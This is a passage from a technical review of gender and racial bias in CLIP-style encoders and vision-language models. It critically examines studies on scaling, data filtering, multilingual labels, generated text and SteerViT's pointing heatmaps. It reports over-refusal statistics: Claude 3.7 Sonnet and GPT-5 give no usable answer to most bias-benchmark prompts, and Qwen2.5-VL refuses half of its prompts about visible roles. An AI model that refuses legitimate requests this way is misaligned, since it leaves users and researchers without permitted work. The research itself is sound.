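Part of the remaining 30–40% is probably noise. A word could be included with 100 captions, but only captions of pictures showing just women or just men counted towards its gender share. With 25 such pictures, the estimate of a true 50% share has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Some words also appear in captions that have little to do with the person shown. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that this explains the weaker fit they found with the So-B-IT word list, which includes many adjectives.

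A straight line is also the wrong shape in theory. If $w$ is the share of women among pictures with a given word, and $b$ is their share among all pictures of just women or just men, the PMI result implies an ideal gap of

$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w}-\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

before division by the scale. This rises by 0.41 as $w$ goes from 50% to 60%, but by 1.21 as it goes from 85% to 95%. Girrbach and colleagues did find that the most male-dominated words had disproportionately strong biases in CLIP. However, fitting a curve instead of a line raised $R^2$ by only one to three percentage points, so the shape accounts for little of the remainder.

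They also found that words appearing about equally often with women and men tended to lean towards men in CLIP, which is harder to explain by simple co-occurrence. The data contain more men, so these words are relatively more common in captions for women, and an ideal model would lean slightly towards women. CLIP may have added a bias, or the pictures of men in the test may match text in general a little better than the pictures of women. Stable Diffusion showed a similar tendency, often drawing men for words that LAION's captions paired mostly with women.

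Associations can also spread indirectly. If a rare job title often appears alongside "secretary", and "secretary" appears mostly with women, a model may link the rare title with women even when the captions containing that title are balanced by gender. Counting direct co-occurrences misses such indirect links, and Girrbach and colleagues consider them the most promising way to improve their predictions. The optimiser and the order of the training data may also affect what a model associates, but testing this would require training CLIP from scratch.

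## How model size, data filtering and language affect bias

Researchers have compared hundreds of public models and found that whether better models are less biased depends on what is counted as bias. Better models could be less biased because a model that reliably recognises a uniform gains less from using the face as a clue. But they could also be more biased, because a model that fits its training data more closely may also learn more of the stereotypes in the captions.

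### Association tests on 131 models

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* covers 131 CLIP-style models with 102 million to 5 billion parameters, trained on 26 datasets. The researchers ran 26 embedding association tests on each model to measure how closely it associates paired groups with pleasant and unpleasant things. The pairs were flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, White and Black Americans, women and men, and young and old people. The groups and the concepts could each be represented by pictures or text. To make the materials less arbitrary, the researchers used the words and pictures that people had rated most pleasant and most unpleasant in earlier surveys. A positive effect size means that a model has the same bias as people, which for gender means associating women more closely with pleasant things.

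They then fitted a regression to separate the effects of different training choices. The training dataset predicted effect sizes best. Architecture, model size and the number of training pairs had no significant effect. Compared with models trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million captioned pictures, effect sizes were 0.61 higher for the DFN datasets, 0.40 for CommonPool, 0.39 for Google's WebLI, 0.36 for DataComp, 0.35 for OpenAI's data, 0.33 for LAION and 0.31 for MetaCLIP.

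CC12M is an unusual baseline because it is far smaller than the other datasets and has a placeholder in place of people's names, which probably weakens associations in the tests that use names. Apart from DFN, the large datasets differ from one another by less than 0.1.

The regression is also a weak test of whether the amount of data matters, because it already accounts for the dataset and can detect an effect of dataset size only where one family of datasets comes in several sizes. Wolfe and colleagues did find such an effect in their study of 43 models, where human-like impressions of traits that a photograph can't show, such as trustworthiness, emerged only in models trained on the largest dataset.

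DFN stands for "data filtering network", a neural network that scores image-caption pairs so that developers can keep the best ones. Developers use such filters to improve accuracy, and the researchers conclude that filtering for performance tends to go with more bias. Their results support this for DFN but not for filtering in general. DFN and DataComp are both selections from CommonPool, but DFN's coefficient is well above CommonPool's and DataComp's is slightly below it.

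It is also unclear how much of DFN's 0.61 concerns people. Eight of the 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, where a large effect size is a sign of a competent model. In tests that compared photographs of people with words, the average effect for race was negative, meaning Black faces were closer to the pleasant words, so a higher score on the race tests can bring a model closer to neutral.

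The same problem affects the study's best-known result, that intrinsic bias often correlates with performance at 0.3 to 0.8. Performance, measured on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks, correlated with bias at 0.71 to 0.82 in the tests on instruments and weapons, and at 0.44 to 0.69 in those on flowers and insects. Among the tests on people, the only significant positive correlation was 0.35, for race when pictures represented both the groups and the concepts. For gender, two correlations were negative (−0.51 and −0.27), so better models favoured women less. Most of the others were not significant. Better models clearly separate pleasant things from unpleasant ones more sharply, but there is little evidence here that their associations about people are more biased.

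### Worst-group accuracy in 194 models

A different way to compare models is to look for the group on which each one makes the most mistakes. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups in a test, then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \text{accuracy on group } g$$

If a model labels hair colour correctly for 95% of people overall but for only 60% of blond men, its worst-group accuracy is at most 60%. Unlike an association test, this measure requires a correct answer that is visible in the picture.

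*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) evaluated 194 public models on two tests. In the first, which uses CelebA, the model must decide whether a celebrity has blond hair. The images are grouped by hair colour and perceived gender, giving four groups. Blond men are the rarest group, and accuracy is usually lowest for them. The second test, UrbanCars, contains no people. The model must distinguish city cars from country cars in composite pictures, where the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a traffic light, may suggest the wrong answer.

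The table gives rank correlations across the models, where 1 would mean that two rankings match exactly.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models tend to do better on CelebA's worst group, but they also tend to have more or better training data. To separate the effects of size and data, Sarridis and colleagues compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size, drawn from 11 sets. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of the 26 pairs, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. On CelebA's worst group, it did worse in 16 pairs, and the average change was −0.6 points.

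That is stronger evidence that size doesn't help than that it harms. If size made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would occur about a third of the time, and the pairs overlap because one model can appear in several. Individual changes were also much larger than the average change. Among four models trained on LAION's 2 billion image-text pairs, worst-group accuracy was 83.3%, 84.4%, 78.9% and 87.6%, from smallest to largest.

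On UrbanCars, the average change was −4.2 points, with 12 improvements and 13 declines. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%, so a model's ImageNet score is almost no help in predicting how it will handle misleading surroundings. The correlation with model size was 0.05, but this depends somewhat on wording, as it rose to 0.19 when the researchers averaged over 80 phrasings of each label.

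Model size correlated most strongly with accuracy when the surroundings matched the car, at 0.52 compared with 0.16 when both the background and the accompanying object were misleading. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of context. If this extends to people, which a test on cars can't establish, a larger model might recognise a surgeon in an operating theatre more reliably without doing better on a surgeon in a kitchen.

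### Two verdicts on filtered data

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that curated data make models more robust to misleading cues, while filtered data seem to make models more biased in the association tests. The two studies classify the datasets differently, with the first treating CommonPool as unfiltered and the second treating it as filtered. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because models trained on DFN-5B had the highest average worst-group accuracy on CelebA (86.2%), and the DFN family also had the largest association-test effects.

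The evidence for curating training data is weaker than the reported gain of up to 25 percentage points suggests. That gain is on UrbanCars, where models trained on a curated set called DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. On CelebA, the two averages were almost equal, at 78.0% and 77.7%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25 points to curation alone, but DFNDR-2B also adds material produced by other trained models, and the two groups of models have different designs. Models trained on DFN-2B, a filtered set without that added material, averaged 62.8% on UrbanCars and 73.3% on CelebA.

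Results for filtered DataComp and unfiltered CommonPool are also mixed. With about a billion training pairs each, the DataComp models scored 81.1% on CelebA and the CommonPool models 52.7%, while both scored 62.0% on UrbanCars. But the CommonPool models were much weaker in general, with 54.0% accuracy on ImageNet against 77.3% for the DataComp models. Models trained on the largest version of CommonPool, with 12.8 billion pairs, reached 82.1% on CelebA without filtering.

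Even so, a filter could easily improve worst-group accuracy and worsen the results of an association test, because the two measure different things. Worst-group accuracy measures whether a model correctly identifies a man as blond, while an association test measures whether it places men closer to unpleasant words, a link for which no photograph provides evidence.

Cleaner data could raise both recognition rates and bias effect sizes without changing the model's average associations. Suppose that photographs of blond men score 0.005 higher on average with "blond" than with "not blond", and that women's photographs have an association score with pleasant words that is on average 0.004 higher than men's. If both kinds of score follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.010 within each group, the model recognises 69% of the blond men, and the effect size for women and pleasant words is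 0.39. If better captions halve the standard deviation to 0.005 and leave the averages unchanged, the model recognises 84% of the blond men, and the effect size rises to 0.74.

Alternatively, the filter may add its own bias. If a filtering network scores the caption "a nurse" higher for an image of a woman than for an image of a man, it will discard a larger share of the images of male nurses, and the remaining data will link nursing with women more strongly than the web did. The average gap between women and men would then grow, not just the effect size.

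To test both measures at once, researchers would need to train the same model separately on a whole pool of web data, a filtered subset and a random subset of the same size. They could then show each version the same matched faces and measure how accurately it identifies something visible, such as glasses, in each group, along with the cosine gap between groups for words such as "criminal". Reporting the gap and the spread of scores separately would distinguish the two explanations. A simpler first step would be to run both kinds of test on the public models that the two studies share, since both took most or all of their models from the OpenCLIP project.

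### Crime labels in small and large models

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared two of OpenAI's CLIP models with four OpenCLIP models trained on LAION. They counted how often each model gave crime labels to people in photographs from FairFace and PATA, which has 4,934 photographs of people in 24 kinds of scene. Their measure of disparity, Max Skew, differs from LinkedIn's MaxSkew. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, Max Skew is (12 − 8)/8, or 0.5, because the first group gets the label 50% more often. For race, they averaged Max Skew over all pairs of groups.

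| Model | Training pairs | Gender gap, FairFace | Gender gap, PATA | Racial gap, FairFace | Racial gap, PATA | Crime labels, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 400 million | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 | 8% |
| CLIP, large | 400 million | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 | 13% |
| OpenCLIP, small | 400 million | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 | 6% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 400 million | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 | 3% |
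| OpenCLIP, small | 2 billion | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 | 5% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 2 billion | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 | 3% |

The larger encoder had a much smaller gender gap in OpenAI's CLIP but usually a larger one in OpenCLIP. Its racial gap was larger in every OpenCLIP comparison, but in OpenAI's CLIP it was larger on one set of photographs and smaller on the other. Training on more LAION data increased the gap in six of eight comparisons. Al Sahili and colleagues write that every measure of bias got worse with more data, which overstates the results even for the crime labels.

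They also call the source of the data the main driver of bias. The results don't support this, because changing the encoder often changed the gaps as much as changing the data did. According to the abstract, LAION data improve gender fairness and worsen racial skew, but the table shows mostly the reverse for crime labels.

When a label is rare, a ratio can make a small gap look like a serious disparity. If half the FairFace photographs show men and half show women, the large OpenCLIP model trained on 400 million pairs gives crime labels to about 4.6% of one gender and 1.4% of the other. For the large CLIP model, the rates are about 14.3% and 11.7%. The gap is roughly three percentage points for both models, but OpenCLIP has a score of 2.18 and CLIP has a score of 0.23. CLIP gets the better score even though it gives crime labels to more than four times as many people.

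The comparison of encoder sizes doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the large encoder also uses smaller image patches (14 pixels wide instead of 32) and a higher resolution. Each row of the table also describes a single model, and Goh and colleagues' neuron study found that otherwise similar models can differ by chance. Several training runs for each combination would show which differences between rows are reliable.

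### The same faces in ten languages

Most multilingual CLIP-style models still take their images from the web, but their text encoders must handle languages with far fewer captions. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested four such models in ten languages. M-CLIP's text encoder was trained to reproduce CLIP's embedding of an English text when given a translation of it. If it did this perfectly, a Finnish phrase would have the same associations with faces as its English counterpart. NLLB-CLIP uses the text encoder from a Meta translation model and was trained on 106,000 images with captions machine-translated into 201 languages. CAPIVARA-CLIP was trained on generated captions in languages with little data, including Portuguese, Hindi and Xhosa. The fourth model was SigLIP 2.

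The researchers conclude that every multilingual model has a stronger gender bias than its English-only counterpart, but their figures are hard to rely on. For example, they report NLLB-CLIP's English score of 2.58 in the text as a gender gap in crime labels, in one table as a gender gap in power and status, and in another as a racial gap in crime labels. The two tables agree on the gender gap in crime labels for FairFace. By that measure, the conclusion holds for M-CLIP (0.87, compared with 0.23 for the large CLIP model) and CAPIVARA-CLIP (1.00, compared with 0.45 for the small OpenCLIP model). It doesn't hold for NLLB-CLIP, which has a gap of 0.07, compared with 1.19 for the small CLIP model whose image encoder it shares.

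The next table shows this gender gap by language, along with the share of all FairFace photographs that received a crime label.

| Language | Gender gap, NLLB-CLIP | Crime labels, NLLB-CLIP | Gender gap, CAPIVARA-CLIP | Crime labels, CAPIVARA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.07 | 12.8% | 1.00 | 3.9% |
| French | 0.06 | 10.3% | 0.17 | 2.7% |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 8.2% | 1.05 | 1.1% |
| Portuguese | 0.17 | 8.0% | 0.44 | 7.3% |
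| Slovenian | 2.12 | 0.6% | 0.31 | 3.5% |
| Hindi | 0.13 | 4.1% | 0.16 | 4.6% |
| Farsi | 0.59 | 8.6% | 0.16 | 3.2% |
| Turkish | 0.11 | 3.2% | 1.08 | 9.1% |
| Finnish | 0.26 | 1.1% | 0.09 | 1.6% |
| Xhosa | 0.02 | 40.5% | 1.22 | 26.8% |

With labels in Xhosa, NLLB-CLIP gave crime labels to two in five people, and M-CLIP did so for 34.5%, compared with 22.0% in English. NLLB-CLIP mislabelled women and men about equally often in Xhosa, so its gender gap was almost zero. An audit that reported only the gap would have rated this as one of the model's fairest results.

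The result could also have causes other than a stereotype. A text encoder trained on little Xhosa may place all the labels close together, which would make the choice between them partly arbitrary. Translation errors are also possible, because the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model translate the labels and checked only some of the translations. The harm to someone whose photograph comes up in a Xhosa search for "thief" is the same whatever the cause, but better translations would fix only the translation errors.

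Al Sahili and colleagues also conclude that languages with grammatical gender consistently magnify bias, but the table doesn't show a consistent pattern. CAPIVARA-CLIP has equally large gaps in Spanish, which has grammatical gender, and Turkish, which doesn't. NLLB-CLIP's highest score, 2.12 in Slovenian, comes from about 60 photographs, roughly 45 showing one gender and 15 the other.

Grammatical gender could still affect the results in a way that has little to do with beliefs about women and men. The Spanish label for a dishonest person is "una foto de una persona deshonesta", where the adjective is feminine to agree with "persona". If the encoder has learned that feminine adjectives usually accompany pictures of women, this label will be closer to women's faces than the English one is. Repeating the test with masculine and feminine nouns for the same trait would measure how much the grammar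 contributes.

Al Sahili and colleagues report that SigLIP 2 had smaller gaps than the other models for words about warmth and power, but that it kept the crime associations of its English counterpart and strengthened them in Xhosa. Its developers' filter targeted some associations with gender in mostly English data, so it may have had little effect on other associations or other languages.

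## How encoder bias shows up in search, generated text and pointing

Bias scores for embeddings mostly predict how image search built on those embeddings treats people. But generative models, and models that point at things in a picture, add further trained parts that can weaken a bias, pass it on or add a new one.

### From association scores to search results

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models and BLIP-2 on six groups: Asian, Black and White women and men. They started with the Chicago Face Database portraits and blended faces within each group to get 1,000 images per group. They then gave each image an association score, using the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant words from a list of about 20,000 that people had rated. If $\bar c_A$ and $\bar c_B$ are the image's average cosine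 similarities to the pleasant and unpleasant words, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its similarities to all 50 words, the score is

$$\frac{\bar c_A-\bar c_B}{\sigma}$$

This is the embedding association test adapted to a single image, so it divides by the spread over words instead of over photographs.

Next, they used each image as a search query, retrieved the 500 closest words from the whole list and averaged the words' pleasantness ratings. A rank correlation between the scores and these averages shows whether the images with worse scores also retrieve less pleasant words. They ran similar tests with other kinds of query:

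| Query | Items searched | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits of people | Pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.81 |
| Phrases naming a group | Pleasant and unpleasant pictures | 0.78 |
| Pleasant and unpleasant pictures | Phrases naming a group | 0.91 |
| Pleasant and unpleasant words | Portraits of people | 0.78 |

The average over all 114 analyses was 0.83, but 42 of these were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words.

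High correlations are unsurprising here, since the score and the search use the same cosines. They also describe differences within a group. A correlation of 0.81 among portraits of Black women means that portraits with worse scores tend to retrieve worse words, but it could be just as high in a model that treated Black women no worse than anyone else.

The strength of the link varied between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures using phrases that name a group, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but only 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the training data mention Asian and Black men less often. They base this on how often the phrases occur in Google's collection of books, which may differ from web captions.

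They also warn that bias carries over more strongly in larger models. For portraits of White women, the correlation was 0.78 in the smaller CLIP model and 0.88 in the larger one. But the correlation also rose, from 0.80 to 0.88, in a baseline check that involved no social groups. The larger model may simply represent pleasantness more consistently, and a closer link between two measures of bias does not mean there is more bias.

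All these searches used the models as released. Ghate and colleagues cite earlier studies in which intrinsic bias poorly predicted bias after further training on a particular task. An encoder's intrinsic bias may also poorly predict bias in generative models, because their developers train a language model to work with the encoder's output.

### Writing about counterfactual images

*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of written output. Five open models, including two versions of LLaVA-1.5, wrote more than 57 million responses to the matched synthetic images in SocialCounterfactuals, given prompts such as "What are 5 keywords that describe the characteristics of this person?" GPT-4o answered a smaller sample.

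A program called Perspective rated the toxicity of each response from 0 to 1. If $t_g$ is the rating for the image of group $g$, the researchers' measure for a set of images is

$$\text{MaxToxicity}=\max_g t_g-\min_g t_g$$

When the prompt asked for a detailed description, the open models' average difference was 0.05 to 0.08 on the sets that varied race and gender. When it asked for keywords about the person's characteristics, the average was 0.10 to 0.20, and the difference in the worst tenth of cases was at least 0.19 to 0.30, depending on the model.

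Chance alone can produce a gap between the highest and lowest ratings in a set of images, and this gap tends to grow with the number of images, so comparing sets of 12 with sets of 30 is misleading. The groups described in the most toxic responses are better evidence of bias. In the sets with the largest gaps, 40% to 50% of the most toxic responses described Black people, who appeared in two of every 12 images. In sets that varied gender and physical characteristics, 60% to 80% described obese people, who appeared in two of every ten.

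Some of the toxicity may come from blunt descriptions, since a word like "fat" can raise the toxicity rating even when it fits the picture. Other responses had no basis in the image. One LLaVA model included "terrorist" among its keywords for a Middle Eastern person, and another model described Latino workers as migrants. When Howard and colleagues asked models to rate job candidates and employees numerically, most groups scored about the same, but the models rated obese people lower on performance and competence.

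To see how much came from the language model, the researchers removed the image and gave each underlying language model a sentence naming the person's group and occupation. MaxToxicity in the two versions correlated at 0.50 to 0.77, so much of the pattern seems to exist without an image encoder. In 10 of 15 comparisons, the 90th percentile of the gaps was higher with images. Howard and colleagues conclude that training a model to use images generally adds toxicity. However, a picture also shows clothes, posture and expression, which give the model more to comment on than a short sentence does.

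GPT-4o had smaller toxicity gaps than the open models, partly because it sometimes refused to answer. It refused 4% to 6% of the keyword requests about obese people, roughly five times the rate for other groups in the same sets.

### A test that avoids refusals

Refusals have since become a much larger problem for bias tests. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried 300 prompts from each of four earlier benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no usable answer to 81–100% of the prompts, and GPT-5 gave none to 49–97%. These figures count answers such as "unsure" as unusable, even though that is the right answer when a question asks which of two strangers is more intelligent. With so few usable answers left, comparisons between groups become unreliable.

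Hirota and colleagues therefore presented the person in the picture as the user. They attached a FairFace portrait, wrote "I've attached my photo" and asked for something unrelated to the photo: a short story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a term such as "entropy", or the answer to an exam question. None of the models they checked refused in a sample of these prompts. They then applied the test to 20 models.

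For the stories, a language model extracts each character's job, education, personality and other attributes. Take one value, such as "engineer", and let $p_g$ be the share of stories with that value that the model wrote for users in group $g$. With $n$ groups, the bias score for that value is

$$100\times\frac{\tfrac12\sum_g\left|p_g-\tfrac1n\right|}{1-\tfrac1n}$$

For two genders, a score of 20 means a split of 60% to 40%. The researchers average these scores over values and kinds of attribute. For the other tasks, they apply the same formula to how often each group gets the more technical explanation and to each group's share of the correct exam answers.

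| Model | Stories, gender | Stories, race | Explanations, gender | Exam answers, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 28.4 | 27.8 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.3 | 21.9 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

Hirota and colleagues conclude that every model uses the user's demographics in unrelated tasks, but their support comes mostly from the stories. GPT-5's score for explanations corresponds to a split of about 52% to 48%, and chance alone would produce a score of about 2 with 2,000 pairs of explanations in each subject. The exam scores are even smaller.

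The story scores also include some chance variation. A job that appeared in only ten stories would score about 25 on average even if the user's gender made no difference, so a model that mentions many unusual jobs could seem more biased. Shuffling the gender labels and recalculating the scores would show how much to subtract. The content of the stories is more persuasive than the scores, since GPT-4o, for example, tended to write about mechanics for men and nurses for women.

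Even a clear result of this kind may be weak evidence about the image encoder. The prompt requires the model to state the character's gender, and Hirota and colleagues accept a match with the user's gender as harmless personalisation. Suppose a woman's photograph leads the model to write about a woman, and the language model then makes her a nurse because the character is female. The image encoder has contributed only the user's perceived gender, and the stereotype comes from the language model. Comparing jobs separately among stories with female characters and among stories with male characters would help to distinguish the encoder's contribution from the language model's.

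In their one comparison with text, the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, the user's gender in a sentence such as "Hi! I'm a woman." Its gender score for stories was 21.4, compared with 27.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with photographs. But the two models were also trained differently. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B the sentence instead of the photograph would isolate the photograph's effect.

### The same students in words and in pictures

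*Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes that kind of comparison within one model, GPT-4o. Its benchmark has 1,350 synthetic portraits of students, which vary in gender, race, socioeconomic status, hobbies and health, and uses three tests adapted from psychology. In the first, the model pairs a student with one of two labels and reports its confidence. The second measures whether a portrait affects how pleasant the model rates an unrelated grey texture. In the third, the model chooses between two equally qualified students, for instance for a recommendation.

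Each test gives an index from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Li and colleagues define severity as the distance from 0.5, so the highest possible severity is 0.5. These are GPT-4o's results with a written description of the student and with a portrait:

| Attribute | Association, text | Association, image | Decision, text | Decision, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.012 | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.187 |
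| Socioeconomic status | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.154 |
| Health | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.128 |
| Gender | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| Hobbies | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

For race, a severity of 0.187 means that one side won about 69% of the decisions when GPT-4o saw images, compared with 51% when it read descriptions. The differences from neutral were statistically significant for race, socioeconomic status and health with images, but none was significant with text.

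Li and colleagues call images a "backdoor" that gets around safety training on text. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have refused more often when the prompt stated race in words. The decision index counts a refusal as a neutral choice, so more refusals would make the text version look fairer. Reporting the refusal rate for each version would show whether this happened. The portraits may also contain details that the descriptions lack, since an image generator has to invent a way to show that a student is poor.

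Even if images do cause more bias, the image encoder may not be the source. Safety training may have taught the language model to be careful around words like "Black" but not around the same information in image vectors.

The benchmark also covers nine other models, whose biases did not always favour the more privileged group. Most models favoured healthier students but also students from poorer backgrounds. Across models and attributes, the association index correlated with the decision index at about 0.73, while the pleasantness index did not correlate with it. The association test uses the models' answers and stated confidence rather than their embeddings, so this correlation is limited evidence about encoders.

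Bias did not vary with model size in a simple way in either 2026 benchmark. In Edu-MMBias, bias in Qwen3-VL was most severe at 8 billion parameters and less severe at 4 billion and 32 billion. Among the LLaVA models, severity fell with size, but these models also differ in design and training. In Hirota and colleagues' stories, larger open models tended to have more racial bias (a correlation of 0.72 with size), but gender bias had almost no relation to size (−0.18).

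### Changing one part of a model

A more direct way to locate a bias is to change one part of a model and keep the rest fixed. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) retrained either CLIP's image encoder or its text encoder on examples that run against gender stereotypes. They then measured the gap between the model's accuracy in identifying men and its accuracy in identifying women. In pictures of two people with different roles, retraining the text encoder reduced this gap from 0.30 to 0.17, and retraining the image encoder reduced it to 0.08. They conclude that CLIP's image encoder is more biased than its text encoder, but that the text side is more biased in PaliGemma 2, a generative model from Google.

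*Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) likewise attributes more gender bias to the image module than to the text module in GLIP, an object detector that takes text prompts. By contrast, in *ViD*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) attribute the error to the language model when LLaVA describes a female guard as a man. They report fewer such errors when the generated text draws more on the image, but they assume their causal diagram is correct and don't test it.

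These experiments show that changing one part of a model can reduce bias, but the bias may have begun in another part. For example, retraining an image encoder could compensate for a bias in the text encoder.

### Pointing at "the person" and "the man"

SteerViT is a model that highlights whatever a prompt names in an image. Given "the red car", it produces a heatmap that should be brightest on the car. In the main version, the image network is DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, so it is not a CLIP-style encoder. A language network, RoBERTa, encodes the prompt. Its developers kept both networks frozen and added six layers through which the prompt can influence the image features. They trained only these layers and a few small components, about 23 million parameters in all, on phrases paired with image regions.

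Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, tested SteerViT with grids of four people. They showed each grid in all four rotations, so that position could not favour anyone, and recorded which person received the most heat. Given the prompt "the person" and grids of two women and two men from FairFace, the model selected a man 84.6% of the time, where parity is 50%. In its training captions, words such as "person" and "someone" referred to a man 63% of the time, so the model exaggerated the imbalance in its data.

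In grids of four women from SocialCounterfactuals who differed only in perceived race, the Black woman was selected as "the man" 75.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Part of this preference was not specific to "man", because she was selected as "the person" 38.4% of the time. The Black women had shorter hair on average in these synthetic images, but most of the effect remained after adjusting for hair length, background brightness and a separate model's masculinity score.

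The effect is much smaller in photographs. With FairFace faces, "the man" selected the Black woman 38.1% of the time. In 100 ordinary photographs of groups of women, it selected a Black woman 61.0% of the time, compared with the 42.0% expected from their share of the women. The preference for men persists in ordinary photographs. In 3,096 photographs showing both women and men, "the person" selected a woman 24.5% of the time, although women made up 48.8% of the people.

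The model selected Black people more often for crime words than for occupation words, by 9.2 percentage points in the synthetic grids, 4.7 in the FairFace grids and 2.6 in ordinary photographs. In the synthetic grids, it selected the Black person 12.8 points more often for "the monkey" than for "the dog". Agarwal and colleagues found the same insulting association in CLIP's labels, but this model does not contain CLIP.

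### Tracing the bias to the added layers

To find the source, Azizi and colleagues first turned down the influence of the added layers. With no influence, the model necessarily produces the same heatmap for every prompt. That heatmap favoured a woman in 54.5% of the mixed FairFace grids and the Black woman in 21.6% of the all-female grids, so the image network alone does not favour men or Black women. As the researchers turned the influence back up, the Black woman's share for the prompt "the man" rose steadily from 21.6% to 75.6%.

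They then changed which layers received the prompt. The last two layers got the actual prompt, while the first four got "the person" every time. This reproduced almost the whole effect:

| Layers that received the actual prompt | Black woman selected for "the man" | Extra selection of Black people for crime words |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 75.6% | 9.2 points |
| Only the last two | 74.6% | 8.6 points |
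| Only the first four | 39.7% | 0.8 points |

The frozen text encoder does not explain the crime result either. In RoBERTa's embeddings, crime words were no closer to "Black" than occupation words ($d=-0.04$). SteerViT also cannot have copied the association directly from its captions, since "criminal", "thief" and "terrorist" appear in none of the 2.3 million phrases in its training data. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the added layers created the association when they connected unfamiliar words to image features. The experiments don't show which training examples led to it. The text encoder is harder to rule out for the monkey result, because some of its measurements showed a slight association with "Black".

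The image network still affects how strong the bias is. Azizi and colleagues tested seven released versions of SteerViT, and all of them selected the Black woman for "the man" too often. The rate of this error ranged from 46.8% in a version built on SigLIP 2 to 75.6% in the main version, so the headline figures come from the version with the highest rate.

CLIPSeg, which also highlights parts of a picture, does use CLIP's frozen encoders. It selected the Black woman for "the man" 25.3% of the time, almost exactly the chance rate, and crime words did not make it select Black people more often. But it followed gender stereotypes about occupations more strongly than SteerViT did. A bias in an encoder can therefore reach one application and not another, and an application can have a bias that tests of its encoders would miss, so testing the encoders doesn't replace testing the finished system.

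### Why SteerViT cannot decline

SteerViT's heatmap comes from a softmax over the image patches, so its values must add up to 1. Like CLIP's scores over a set of labels, the heatmap can't show that nothing matches. If a user asks for "the criminal" in a holiday photograph, one of the people will still get the highest values.

Azizi and colleagues tested whether a flatter heatmap indicates that the model found no good match for a prompt. They compared prompts with a correct answer in the image, such as "the police officer" where one is visible, with prompts that have none, such as "the pizza" where there is no pizza, or "the criminal". A randomly chosen prompt of the second kind gave a flatter heatmap than one of the first kind 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

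The model's pre-softmax scores were better at detecting absent objects (0.88) than at separating "the criminal" from visible roles (0.76). The second task differs because people are present and the problem is the request itself. Some other models can decline, but do so too often. Qwen2.5-VL refused 82% of prompts about sensitive attributes that aren't visible, but also 51% of prompts about visible roles.

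The researchers' retrained version, SafeSteer, adds one more option to the softmax. If $s_i$ is the score of patch $i$ and $s_\varnothing$ is a learned score for declining, the probability of declining is

$$p_\varnothing=\frac{e^{s_\varnothing}}{e^{s_\varnothing}+\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

They trained this option together with the added layers. The training target was an even spread over the four people when a prompt gave no visual reason to prefer anyone, and declining when it named an absent object or an attribute such as religion or criminality.

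With SafeSteer, the model selected the Black woman for "the man" 29.4% of the time, down from 75.6%, and the extra selection of Black people for crime words fell from 9.2 percentage points to 1.4. Accuracy on ordinary pointing tasks fell only from 82.6% to 81.9%. Teaching the model to decline without training it towards an even spread of selections left the share for "the man" at 69.9%, so the ability to refuse did little by itself to make the remaining answers fairer.

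The improvement was smaller outside the synthetic grids. In ordinary photographs, "the person" selected a woman 37.6% of the time, up from 24.5% but still below parity, and the effect of crime words fell only from 2.6 points to 1.8. In FairFace grids, "the face", a prompt not in the training set, selected a woman 18.7% of the time, down from 28.2%.

SafeSteer also depends on its list of forbidden requests. It declined 99.8% of the sensitive words from its training and 62% of similar words held out of training. But in ordinary photographs it never declined "the immigrant", "the Mexican" or "the Arab", so it would still point to someone as an immigrant because of how they look.

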